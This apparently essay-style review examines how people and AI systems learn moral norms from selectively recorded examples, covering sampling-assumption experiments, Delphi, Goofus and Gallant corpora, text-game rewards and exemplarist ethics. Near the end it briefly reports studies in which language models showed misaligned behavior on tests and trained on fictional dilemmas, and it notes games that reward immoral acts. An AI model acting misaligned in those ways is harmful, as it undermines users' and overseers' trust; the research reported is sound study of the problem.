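People also tend to assume that an act is allowed if no rule forbids it. According to May, Nichols argues that they could learn this assumption from the way teachers choose examples. The assumption is reasonable if a teacher would have mentioned any important prohibition, but it is risky for someone learning from an archive, because nobody compiled the archive to teach a complete set of rules.

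### Do people consider how their examples were chosen?

A *sampling assumption* is a learner's belief about how the examples it sees were chosen. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people draw different conclusions from identical examples under different sampling assumptions. Their experiments were about animals and rocks, not norms, but the reasoning is the same.

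In the first experiment, 100 students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island, trying to learn which animals had "plaxium blood." All saw 20 small birds that had it. Half were told that the expedition had time to examine only small birds, and the other half that it had examined only animals that had tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many out of ten animals of various other kinds, from pigeons to lizards, had plaxium blood.

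If the expedition looked only at small birds, the sample provides little evidence about lizards. If it looked at any animal that tested positive for plaxium, lizards with plaxium could have turned up, so their absence suggests that lizards don't have it. As this reasoning predicts, the students in the second group gave lower estimates for other animals. The data were about 14 times as likely if the selection method affected the estimates as if it did not.

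Some students in each group also saw five other animals, including an eagle and a frog, that did not have plaxium blood. This greatly lowered the estimates of those who thought the expedition had at first looked only at small birds. There was no clear evidence that it affected the other group, who could already infer something from the absence of other animals. For norms, this suggests that when a record could only have included one kind of violation, a few clear examples of permitted conduct may be more informative than many more violations.

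In the second experiment, 225 online participants learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. They saw only small rocks, all of which contained plaxium. Some were told that the robot collecting the rocks had a claw too small for large ones, and others that it had used a camera that detected plaxium. After two rocks, there was no clear difference between the groups. After six, the people who had been told about the camera were less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium, and the evidence for a difference was even stronger after twelve. This fits the size principle, since the absence of large rocks could easily be due to chance in a small sample but is less likely to be in a larger one. The result may depend on watching the sample grow, because sample size made no difference in another experiment, in which separate groups saw samples of different sizes.

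People were worse at taking into account how common each kind of rock was. If large rocks are very rare, their absence from a small sample means little, even if the robot could have picked them up. In the third experiment, 789 participants learned either that large rocks were common and small ones rare or the reverse, but this did not clearly change the effect of the selection method. The effect did change in the fourth experiment, where the researchers made the difference in numbers more extreme and displayed it prominently. Three other experiments with less prominent displays produced no consistent evidence of a change.

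The basic effect of the selection method, by contrast, appeared in all nine experiments. But the researchers made the task easy by explaining the selection method clearly, and online participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions before continuing. Newspaper readers get no such explanation. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory may not understand how their evidence was selected, or even know that anything is missing.

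These averages also hide large differences between people. Goswami and Hayes (2023) report in *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* that only around half of the participants in a follow-up study clearly adjusted for the selection method. Most of the others drew the same conclusions however the sample was selected. People with better working memory, and those more inclined to question their first answer, were more likely to adjust.

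Goswami and Hayes found a similar split in one of their experiments, where 84 of 170 people showed no sign of adjusting in the right direction before any training. This figure is rough because each person solved only two problems with each selection method, so a careless answer could have put someone who understood the difference among the 84.

The training used colored balls in a bag, some of which contained prizes. In one example, balls of two colors were stuck in the bag, so a sample of the third color gave no information about them. In another, the sample contained only balls known to hold prizes, so the absence of the other two colors was informative. Participants then practiced and learned which answers were correct.

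In an experiment with 201 people, those who received training adjusted more than those who did not. The experiment with 170 people tested everyone before and after training, and found no significant improvement overall. The 84 who had not adjusted at first did improve, but people picked for unusually low scores usually do better when retested, because some of the low scores were due to chance. The comparison between trained and untrained people avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that training works.

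People can also revise their conclusions if they learn about the selection method late. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) gave participants one explanation of how a sample had been selected, then retracted it and gave them another. The participants based their conclusions on the corrected explanation. An earlier study had found that explanations had little effect if they came after the sample, possibly because that study used unfamiliar rocks from an imaginary planet instead of familiar animals. Someone who has already read a hundred stories about heroes might therefore still benefit from learning how reporters chose those stories.

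In the experiment on causes of death, a warning about media publicity did not improve people's estimates, but that warning was general. The participants in the plaxium experiments learned exactly which cases could not have appeared, so they knew which conclusions to avoid.

Learners can also go wrong by assuming that somebody chose the examples to teach them something. People usually generalize further from varied examples than from similar ones. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) found that this effect depends on believing that a helpful person selected the examples. If a teacher tells a class about a farmer, a nurse and a king who all kept their promises, the students can reasonably infer that everyone should keep promises. Three news stories about the same people are weaker evidence for that rule, because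 reporters probably chose them for other reasons.

### Rules that apply only to some people

Some rules apply to everyone and others only to certain groups. For example, a cashier may take money from the register but a customer may not. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) studied how people tell the difference when they see only violations and nobody explains whom the rule covers.

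The researchers showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants, most often divided into two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a certain item of clothing, such as a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, were each pointed out as breaking a rule. They had to judge whether ribbon wearers in the other group were breaking it too.

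The researchers varied the size of the group that the four violators came from. If the rule applies to everyone, four Glerks in a row are unremarkable when Glerks make up 80% of the island. They would be quite a coincidence when Glerks make up only 20%, so in that case the rule probably applies only to Glerks. Participants likewise applied the rule to the other group more often when the violators' group was larger. They did so 28% of the time when that group made up 20% of the island, 39% when it made up half, and 48% when it made up 80%.

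But they were much more cautious than the size principle would suggest. If the rule covered every ribbon wearer and the video picked violators at random, the chance that all four violators would come from the 20% group would be about (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so the evidence would favor the narrower rule by about 625 to 1. For the 80% group, the same calculation gives only 2.4 to 1. Yet 54% of interpretable responses limited the rule to the violators' group in the first case, and 43% did in the second.

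Partington and colleagues also compared people's answers with a statistical model and concluded that people may be biased toward thinking rules apply to everyone. Alternatively, some participants may have doubted that the violators in the video were chosen at random. If the video would have shown only one group no matter what, the four examples are no evidence about the other group, so participants were right to hesitate.

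In a second study of 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. The researchers argue that people therefore don't need an inborn tribal bias to learn rules that apply only to some groups.

Learners without such a bias can still reach the wrong conclusion if the record is skewed. Suppose a town bans drinking in its parks, and one in five of the people who drink there are teenagers. Police officers report the teenagers and ignore the adults. A learner reads four reports, all about teenagers. If it takes them for a random sample of violations, it will favor the conclusion that the ban covers only teenagers over the conclusion that it covers everyone by 625 to 1. If it knows that officers never report adults, the reports give it no reason to prefer either conclusion.

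But the first learner might be right about the injunctive norm. If nobody minds adults drinking in the park, people blame only teenagers for it, whatever the law says. To find out, the learner would have to see how people react when an adult opens a beer, and the police reports don't cover that.

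## What have AI systems learned from recorded examples of conduct?

Researchers have trained several AI systems to judge conduct from written examples. Most of the examples came from internet forums, advice columns, children's comics and paid writers. Few of the people who assembled these collections were trying to sample ordinary life, so each collection is selective in its own way.

### Where Delphi's examples came from

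Delphi is a system that researchers put online in 2021. A user types in an action such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend," and Delphi replies with a short verdict, in this case "it's rude." It learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. The judgments come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The judgments are evidence about injunctive norms, but they contain very little information about how often people do anything.

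The researchers built the Norm Bank from existing datasets. By the counts in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, about 87% of it comes from Social Chemistry, whose creators collected 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short stories about everyday life. Crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example, that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Smaller parts of the Norm Bank come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

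Situations enter each source in a different way. The last column of this table is inferred from how the sources work, not from measurements.

| Source | How a situation gets in | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Am I the Asshole?" forum | Someone in a dispute asks strangers to judge them | Conduct that nobody questions |
| Confessions forum | Someone wants to admit to something | Conduct that people feel no need to admit |
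| Dear Abby | Someone writes for advice and the column prints the letter | Problems that people solve themselves |
| Everyday short stories | A writer thinks of an event worth telling | Events too dull for a story |
| ETHICS | Someone writes a clear-cut case | Cases that divide people |
| Moral Stories | A crowdworker invents one good and one bad way to act | How often people choose each |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Someone posts a remark online | Remarks that people make only in private |

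These filters can skew a moral judgment even if every crowdworker judges fairly. Suppose 1,000 people cancel dinner with a friend. In 900 cases they have a good reason and the friend doesn't mind, and in the other 100 the friend is rightly angry. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second write to a forum, it will receive 9 accounts of harmless cancellations and 20 of wrong ones. A system trained on the forum might answer correctly whenever the user describes the circumstances. But if the user types only "canceling dinner with a friend," the system has to infer the circumstances from its examples, in which 69% of cancellations are wrong, compared with 10% in reality.

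Forum posts may also have made Delphi's default verdict on ignoring a friend's phone call harsher. People often miss calls because they are cooking or driving, and few of them ask a forum about it. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not train a second Delphi on a random sample of ignored calls. Delphi did change its answer to "it's ok" when the user added that the two friends had just had a fight.

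The mix of good and bad conduct in the Norm Bank also reflects choices by its compilers. In the portion that the researchers used to check Delphi during development, about a third of the judgments of situations were negative. Moral Stories contains exactly one bad action for every good one, and neither figure estimates how often people behave badly.

The collection also holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. The researchers reworded each example in several ways, so roughly 12,000 stories in Moral Stories became 144,000 examples, and 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry became more than 1.4 million. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the Social Chemistry rules were labeled by only one annotator each. A judgment that appears five times in the Norm Bank may therefore be one person's opinion.

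### What Delphi got right and wrong

Delphi scored 92.8% on examples it had not seen, the average of 91.2% for judging situations and 94.3% for agreeing or disagreeing with statements. A judgment counted as correct if most of three crowdworkers found it plausible. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, scored 82.8% after seeing 30 examples. Delphi also outscored somewhat later models. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples.

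The test examples came from the Norm Bank, so they had passed the same filters as the training examples. The score is good evidence that Delphi could predict how crowdworkers would judge the kinds of situation people write about, but it is no evidence about situations that people rarely bring to a forum or a columnist.

The score is also a poor guide to whether Delphi could tell a duty from a good act that goes beyond duty. In one test, Delphi had to sort situations into good, bad and "discretionary," meaning up to the individual. It got 80.4% right. When the researchers merged the good and discretionary categories, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of its errors came from confusing good conduct with optional conduct. An automatic check of its written verdicts treated "it's good" and "you should" as the same answer, so a system that called every kindness a duty could have passed.

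Some of Delphi's worst mistakes involved acts that hardly anyone asks about. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that could mislead it, though a person would judge it easily. They acknowledge that the Norm Bank had too few examples of such trade-offs. One would expect this gap if the recording filter drops obvious cases. People don't write to an advice column to ask whether genocide is wrong, so a system that learns from advice columns has to infer the answer from other examples.

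Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice with about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of them. The error rate was highest, at 6.1%, for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording can sound like a claim about how the world is, so part of the apparent prejudice may have reflected the fact that poor people often don't enjoy their rights.

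Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy, beautiful and non-disabled people, though less often than to disadvantaged groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest this could be because writers rarely mention that someone is, for example, non-disabled unless they are criticizing privilege. If so, this is reporting bias, because most sentences about non-disabled people don't use the word and those that do are unusually critical.

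In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) argue that data from forums such as Reddit may contain inappropriate and biased examples, which could lead to biased moral decisions. This objection is plausible, but they were presenting a rival dataset and did not test how much of Delphi's behavior came from Reddit. They also point out that Delphi can't identify the principle behind a verdict.

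Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. Their annotators were mainly educated white Americans, and Delphi's answers about other cultures were uneven in quality. It predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but also that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive. The researchers trained an improved version on queries Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration, using new judgments from crowdworkers. This cut its error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

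These results are now mostly of historical interest, since Delphi was a small system by current standards.

### Learning from Goofus and Gallant

The comic strip about Goofus and Gallant, mentioned earlier, has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Its writers made up the boys' conduct to teach a lesson, rather than recording real behavior. Their choices replace all three filters, and every example comes with a label.

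Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and trained several models on half of them. The best model correctly identified whether a sentence from the other half described proper behavior 90.8% of the time. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8%. The correct answer was whatever the strip's writers had intended, and only the model had studied hundreds of their examples, so its higher score does not show that it understood good conduct better than the people did. In the newer study, a similar model reached 94%, while a program that only detected positive or negative sentiment scored 62%, so the models had learned more than the difference in sentiment between Goofus's panels and Gallant's.

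What the model had learned carried over less well to other stories. Frazier and colleagues tested the same model on plot events from a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and it got 74.1% right without further training. Judging from the paper's other figures, about 74% of the events had the same label, so always giving that label would have done just as well. On summaries of science fiction, the model got 65% right and another model got 73%, compared with about 63% for always guessing the more common label. After some training on the new stories, both models got between 84% and 87% right on both collections.

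The change in subject matter is an obvious reason for the drop, since the comic never shows Goofus forging a friend's name on a debt. The labels also meant different things: the comic's reflected its writers' view of how a child should behave, while the annotators of the other stories had considered whether the behavior was surprising. The proportion of good to bad labels changed as well. Each strip shows one boy behaving well and the other badly, so a model trained on the comic would predict bad conduct about as often as good.

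The comic has no category for optional acts either. Gallant studies before he watches television, which his parents may well require, and presumably also does favors that nobody would blame him for skipping. Both get the label "proper." A model could learn from these examples to recognize conduct that adults approve of without learning which acts are duties.

Clear labels also make mixed conduct hard to classify. Al Nahian and colleagues give the example of a boy who says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry." Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, and their model performed poorly on such cases.

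Al Nahian and colleagues also wanted labels that named the principle behind each action, and had 150 crowdworkers choose from a list of 27 values such as being responsible. The workers often disagreed, partly because one action can fit several principles, so the researchers had GPT-4o choose two principles for each action. Human reviewers accepted at least one of the two in 93% of a sample of 100 cases, and both in 61%. But the reviewers saw the model's choices before judging them, and people may accept a reasonable suggestion they would not have thought of themselves. The new labels are more consistent than the old ones, partly because they leave out real disagreement among people about what the comic teaches.

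### Describing facts and judging violations

The question annotators are asked can also change what a system learns. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four made-up rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content.

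For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments. Twenty people per item, who did not see the rule, said whether the item had each of the three features. If someone said any feature was present, the researchers counted this as a violation. Another twenty people read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of those that people disagreed about.

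A gap of this size matters most in close cases. Suppose 11 of 20 people in one group say a dog in a photo is large, but only 8 of 20 in another say it breaks a ban on large dogs. A system that follows the majority would evict the dog if it had learned from the first group's answers, but not if it had learned from the second's.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both kinds of labels and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about the same as from discarding between half and 95% of the training data. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm someone, whereas describing a photo harms no one. This explanation is untested, but they ruled out some others. For example, the gap remained when they told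 the first group what the features were for, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office.

This distortion has been measured directly. It is not selection bias, since both groups saw the same items, but a learner can face both problems at once. A police file or a news story often records what someone did without recording whether anyone thought it broke a norm. A system that treats every recorded shove as a violation will probably be stricter than the people whose norms it is meant to learn. Datasets that leave out divisive cases, as ETHICS does, would also hide much of this problem, because it is largest where people disagree.

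The study used invented rules with nothing at stake, and all participants came from one online platform. Real judges might be harsher or more lenient. The gap could also reverse for norms where people think letting an offender go is worse than blaming an innocent person.

### Games that reward bad conduct

Some AI systems learn by acting and receiving a reward, which works like a label on each action. Games are convenient for training them because they keep score automatically. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined what behavior the scores reward. They used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Over six months, a team of students went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and marked morally significant events, from theft and animal cruelty to acts of kindness.

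The researchers then counted how often experts acted immorally when playing for the highest score. Of the actions that earned a reward, 17.2% were immoral. In one game, the player gains points by killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In others, the player gets no reward for helping an old man and no penalty for blowing pepper in a butler's face. The expert routes included few unnecessary immoral actions, so the games probably required most of the immoral actions in the 17.2%.

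The figure depends on a broad definition of immorality. The annotators marked an action as immoral if it was bad in some respect, even if something else outweighed it. Stealing a key to free a prisoner would count. So the percentage of rewarded actions that were wrong overall is probably lower.

A system that imitated the experts would have no evidence that the players were following the rules of a fictional world, or that they would never treat a real butler that way. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that future systems might pick up harmful habits from training on many such games. They measured the bias in the rewards, but its spread to conduct outside the games was a prediction.

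As a remedy, they trained a language model on ETHICS and used it to discourage a game-playing system from actions that the model classified as immoral. The system behaved better and made about as much progress in the games as before. ETHICS is one of the datasets in the Norm Bank, so the remedy used one selective record to make up for the faults of another. It worked because the two were selective in different ways. The game designers rewarded whatever solved the puzzle, while ETHICS concentrated on clear cases of right and wrong.

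### Do language models exaggerate rare events?

Language models learn from far more text than any moral dataset contains, but that text has the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme found in their counts of murders and hugs. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether models correct for it. They had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ___." They then compared the models' scores for various verbs with how often the verbs appeared in web text, and with estimates of how often the events happen in an American's life.

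The table shows four of the events as a share of all those the researchers compared.

| Event | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 24% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Dying | under 0.000001% | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being arrested | under 0.000001% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Being murdered | under 0.000001% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

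Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models overcame reporting bias to some extent, since they captured trivial facts that people rarely state, but also exaggerated rare and newsworthy events even more than the web text did. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, all three models were further from real life than the text was.

The results for individual events are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. RoBERTa gave murder, arrest and death higher shares than the web text did, GPT-2 gave all three lower shares, and BERT gave a higher share only to murder. Murder was about 8.5 times as common as breathing in the web text, 9.7 times in RoBERTa's scores, 4.6 times in GPT-2's and 2.5 times in BERT's. By this measure, GPT-2 and BERT were less biased than the web text, although all three models were still far from the real frequencies.

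It is also unclear what the scores mean. The models had learned to predict text, and "the person is breathing" is a rare sentence, so a model could give it a low score and still, in some sense, contain the information that people breathe all the time. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies, but note that researchers often used them to estimate plausibility.

The same tendency appeared in the models' predictions about the consequences of actions. When Shwartz and Choi asked what happened after a man received a parking ticket, one model predicted that he had to pay it, but two versions of GPT-2 predicted that he was arrested. A learner that relied on the second prediction would greatly overestimate how seriously people take parking violations. These examples were not a systematic count, so they do not show how often such errors occurred.

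All three models are tiny by today's standards, and their scores are not evidence of current models' judgments. Newer models can also answer direct questions about frequency, which removes some of the ambiguity. For example, GPT-4 could report the true average in the "glubbing" experiment, though the researchers had just given it the data. GPT-4.5's error about reading in church may mean that reporting bias still affects judgments of everyday conduct, but researchers did not measure the error's cause.

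### Whose judgments do models match?

If some people's opinions are more likely than others' to enter the training data, models may learn one group's norms as if everyone shared them. Galarnyk and colleagues compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, each rated by 50 of the annotators. Each rating was an estimate of what share of people would agree with the rule, chosen from five options ranging from under 1% to over 90%.

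The researchers numbered the answers from 0 to 4 and measured the distance between a model's answer and the most common human answer. If most people chose "75% to 90%" and the model's answer was "over 90%," the distance was 1. They then worked out which demographic groups each model was closest to.

Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models tend to match younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence is weaker for wealth than for age. Eight models were closest to people with incomes between $75,000 and $100,000, and the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to the group earning under $30,000. The models split almost evenly between those closest to men and those closest to women.

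These results are not 11 independent findings, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. The three patterns may also be a single one, since young adults are less likely to be married or have children. With only 100 annotators, some of the groups must have been small. Naming the closest group also doesn't show how much closer it was than the next.

The wording of the question could matter more than the group. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was off by about 0.8 steps on average with the plain question, but by about 2.5 when the researchers added a description of the options. Most of the other models changed less, but a difference between age groups would still have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from wording effects like this.

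The models also agreed with one another slightly more than the human annotators did, although agreement was low in both groups. A user who asks several models may therefore get less varied answers than one who asks several people. The reason models match younger adults is unknown. Young people may write more of the text that models learn from, or developers' later training may favor young people's opinions. The study compared finished models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

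Its rules came from the same forums, advice column and stories as most of the Norm Bank, so it can only show whether models and people agree about conduct that somebody found worth writing about.

### Does changing the examples change the conduct?

Researchers have directly measured several distortions: the gap between factual labels and judgments of violations, the rewards for immoral acts in games, the inflated scores for murder in older models, and the closer match with young Americans. They have mostly not measured how much the selection of examples contributed to what a model does, which requires an experiment that changes only the examples.

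Tice and colleagues (January 2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The models' scores for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people want from an AI, fell from 45% to 9%. This is strong evidence that the mix of examples can change conduct, at least in models of that size. The effect could differ in the best current systems, which are much more capable and go through more training afterward.

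In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so the kind of example mattered as well as the number.

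The documents about AI in both studies are only indirect evidence of what models learn from records of human conduct. A model may treat a story about an AI as a description of how it should act, and a story about a bystander in a street fight as information about somebody else. Even if it learned from skewed news stories that bystanders rarely help, it might still advise a user to call the police. To test this, researchers could train two models on text that differs only in how often bystanders help in fights, 90% of the time for one model and 10% for the other. They could then ask both models how often people help, whether people should help, and what to do about a fight outside a bar.

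## Should a learner of norms want a representative record?

A piano student listens to recordings of great pianists rather than a random sample of people playing the piano. We would not usually call this selection bias, because the student wants to know how to play well, not how people usually play. Arguably, the same is true of norms, because they concern what people ought to do, and counting what people actually do cannot settle that. A learner might therefore learn norms better from examples of conduct chosen for their moral quality than from a random sample, which would include plenty of selfishness and indifference.

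This argument depends on three assumptions: frequencies don't matter to norms, the people who choose the examples can recognize good conduct, and learners will draw the right lessons from good examples. Each is only partly true.

### When frequencies matter

Frequencies matter to both descriptive and injunctive norms. For injunctive norms, the relevant frequency is how often people blame bystanders who don't call the police, rather than how often bystanders call. A learner needs a representative sample of those reactions, which ten angry letters picked by an editor for their eloquence would not provide.

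A whole group can expect the wrong thing, so what people expect doesn't settle what they ought to do. Caribbean planters presumably expected obedience from the people they enslaved, and an accurate survey of planters would not have made that expectation right. The argument for chosen examples is most convincing here. Even so, deciding what to do depends partly on frequencies, such as how often rescue attempts succeed.

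Random samples also contain few rare cases. Suppose one everyday act in 100,000 involves a risk to somebody's life. A random sample of 10,000 acts would have about a 90% chance of containing no such acts. To learn how to behave in an emergency, a learner therefore needs someone to look specifically for records of emergencies, although that person could still choose among them at random.

### Pointing to good people

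Chosen examples matter most in exemplarism, a moral theory that Zagzebski (2010) set out in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*. Zagzebski proposes defining a good person by pointing to an example, such as Confucius or Saint Francis of Assisi, and meaning anyone like that. People could talk about gold in the same way long before they knew its atomic structure, by pointing to a piece and meaning whatever was the same element. In her theory, people pick out exemplars by admiring them, and should trust their admiration if it survives reflection and criticism. They can then learn from stories and psychological research what makes the exemplars good.

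Zagzebski defines other moral concepts by reference to exemplars. A virtue is a trait we admire in them. The right act is the one they would consider best supported by reasons in the circumstances. A duty is an act they would feel guilty for not doing.

If this is correct, a learner doesn't need a random sample of humanity, just as a chemist studying gold doesn't need a random sample of rocks. But the learner may need a representative sample of good people, because they may differ from one another in a way that pieces of pure gold don't. Zagzebski cites research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggests three types of exemplar: just, brave and caring. Suppose the three are equally common, but brave people are ten times as likely as the others to become famous. Then 10 of every 12 famous exemplars will be brave, and a learner who studies them may conclude that goodness is mainly courage.

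Reflection can't correct for people missing from the record, because people can admire only those they have heard of. Someone who thinks carefully about every known officer of the Haitian Revolution will still overlook those who left no trace.

In earlier work, Zagzebski concedes that a community could choose its exemplars so badly that even its concept of the good is mistaken. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) doubts that people could be wrong about most exemplars, just as they couldn't be wrong that most of what they call water is water. The earlier position is more plausible because, as she pointed out there, admiration can be misplaced in a way that pointing to a liquid and naming it cannot.

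Birondo (2017), reviewing Zagzebski's later book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, worries about what happens when cultures admire different people. He writes that the theory had better not imply that "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll" settles the matter. If it did, exemplarism would still need a representative sample of admirers. Zagzebski answers that only admiration that survives conscientious reflection over time counts, but people in different cultures might reflect conscientiously and still disagree.

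### What stories of exemplars leave out

Zagzebski's example of a hero is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life hiding Jews from the Nazis in the sewers for months. Birondo points out that Socha at first helped only because they paid him, and apparently hoped to make up for his past sins. A story that left out the money would make Socha easier to admire but would mislead a learner about how rescues begin, since someone who starts with mixed motives can end up doing something very brave.

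Faults and setbacks may even make a story more useful as a model. *Can Exemplars Promote Character Development in the Wake of Adversity* (Mendonca, Brady and Jayawickreme, 2023) describes the philosopher Ian Kidd's argument that including adversity in such stories may increase admiration for the exemplar and help people emulate them more effectively.

Birondo also finds it bewildering that Zagzebski avoids discussing contemptible people. The omission is a practical problem for a learner as well as a gap in the theory. Someone who sees only admirable acts has no examples of merely acceptable acts or wrong ones, so they can't tell where the boundary between them lies. They also can't tell which admirable acts are duties and which are supererogatory.

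A learner could instead start from ordinary conduct. In *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, Stueber (2023) draws on Adam Smith to argue that moral concepts emerge from everyday life. If so, a collection of exemplars would leave out much of what a learner needs.

### Does AI research show that people need exemplars?

Han defends exemplars with evidence from computer science in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* Early diagnostic programs followed rules written by engineers, such as diagnosing diabetes if blood sugar was above a certain level. They worked well on textbook cases and badly on irregular ones. Programs that learn patterns from examples are more flexible and usually more accurate. Han concludes that moral education also needs examples, in the form of admirable people who show how to balance several virtues at once. Han thinks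 the case is stronger because human morality is more complicated than the tasks these programs perform.

The evidence supports learning from examples, but "examples" here means instances of any kind, not just models to imitate. A program that diagnoses diabetes learns from patients who have it and patients who don't. If engineers trained it only on people in perfect health, it could not recognize the disease. By analogy, moral learners need a wide variety of cases, including bad ones, together with sound judgments of them. The complexity of morality does not show that exemplars are the solution either, since the failure of one method on a hard problem does not mean that another will succeed.

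Han anticipates some of this, acknowledging that language models pick up prejudices from their examples and that students surrounded by bad conduct may do the same. He recommends exemplars from diverse backgrounds, discussion with a mentor, and even bad examples. He also cites research in which language models did better when their examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. A story about a woman who stops a fight might similarly teach more if it explains why she thought it was safe to step in.

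The experiments with stories about well-behaved AI suggest that training AI systems on chosen examples can still improve their conduct.

### Heroes who say they only did their duty

J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes" explains why even excellent examples can teach the wrong standard. Moral theories had traditionally sorted acts into duties, wrongs and morally indifferent acts. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* sets out Urmson's case against this division. Some heroic acts are duties, as when a doctor stays with patients in a plague-ridden city although fear would keep most doctors from doing so. But when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others, his act fits none of the three categories. Nobody could reasonably demand his sacrifice, so it is not a duty, and it is plainly neither wrong nor indifferent. A learner that treated every hero's act as a duty would therefore demand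 too much of people.

Elizabeth Pybus disputes Urmson's conclusion in a reply also called *Saints and Heroes*, arguing that heroic acts belong within the traditional categories. Heroes often seem to agree. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape from the Nazis, said, "I did my duty. That is all." According to Archer, Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay think we should believe such people because heroes are probably better judges of morality than onlookers. Others think that heroes are being modest, or that they mean their character left them no choice, which is different from having a duty.

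Selection could also produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 people have a chance to hide a fugitive. A hundred of them consider it a duty, and half of those hide the fugitive. The other 900 consider it optional, and 5% of those do the same. Of the 95 rescuers, 50 (53%) consider it a duty, compared with 10% of everyone who had the chance. Interviews with heroes are therefore poor evidence of what people generally expect of one another, though this doesn't refute Hale and Finlay, who trust heroes for their judgment and not their numbers.

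The disagreement matters for exemplarism too. Many rescuers of Jews told the researchers Samuel and Pearl Oliner that they could not have forgiven themselves for acting differently. If a duty is whatever exemplars would feel guilty for not doing, their rescues were duties. Zagzebski's later definition, which Birondo quotes, adds that exemplars would also blame others for not doing it, so an act that exemplars demand only of themselves is not a duty. To apply this definition, a learner has to know whether the rescuers would blame others, and an account of a rescue may not mention that.

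### A bystander and a man with a knife

Suppose a man with a knife attacks someone outside a bar. A bystander could grapple with the attacker, shout from across the street, call the police from a safe place, or walk away and tell nobody.

Archer describes a view on which heroic acts would be duties if they did not involve so much sacrifice or risk. On this view, calling the police is a duty because it involves almost none of either, while grappling with the attacker is not. Shouting is harder to classify because it may draw the attacker's attention. An on-duty police officer probably has to accept more risk than other people, much like Urmson's doctor.

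A learner that took the person who grapples as its standard would blame the caller for cowardice. It might also group the caller with the person who walked away, because both did less than the hero, although only the person who walked away neglected a duty.

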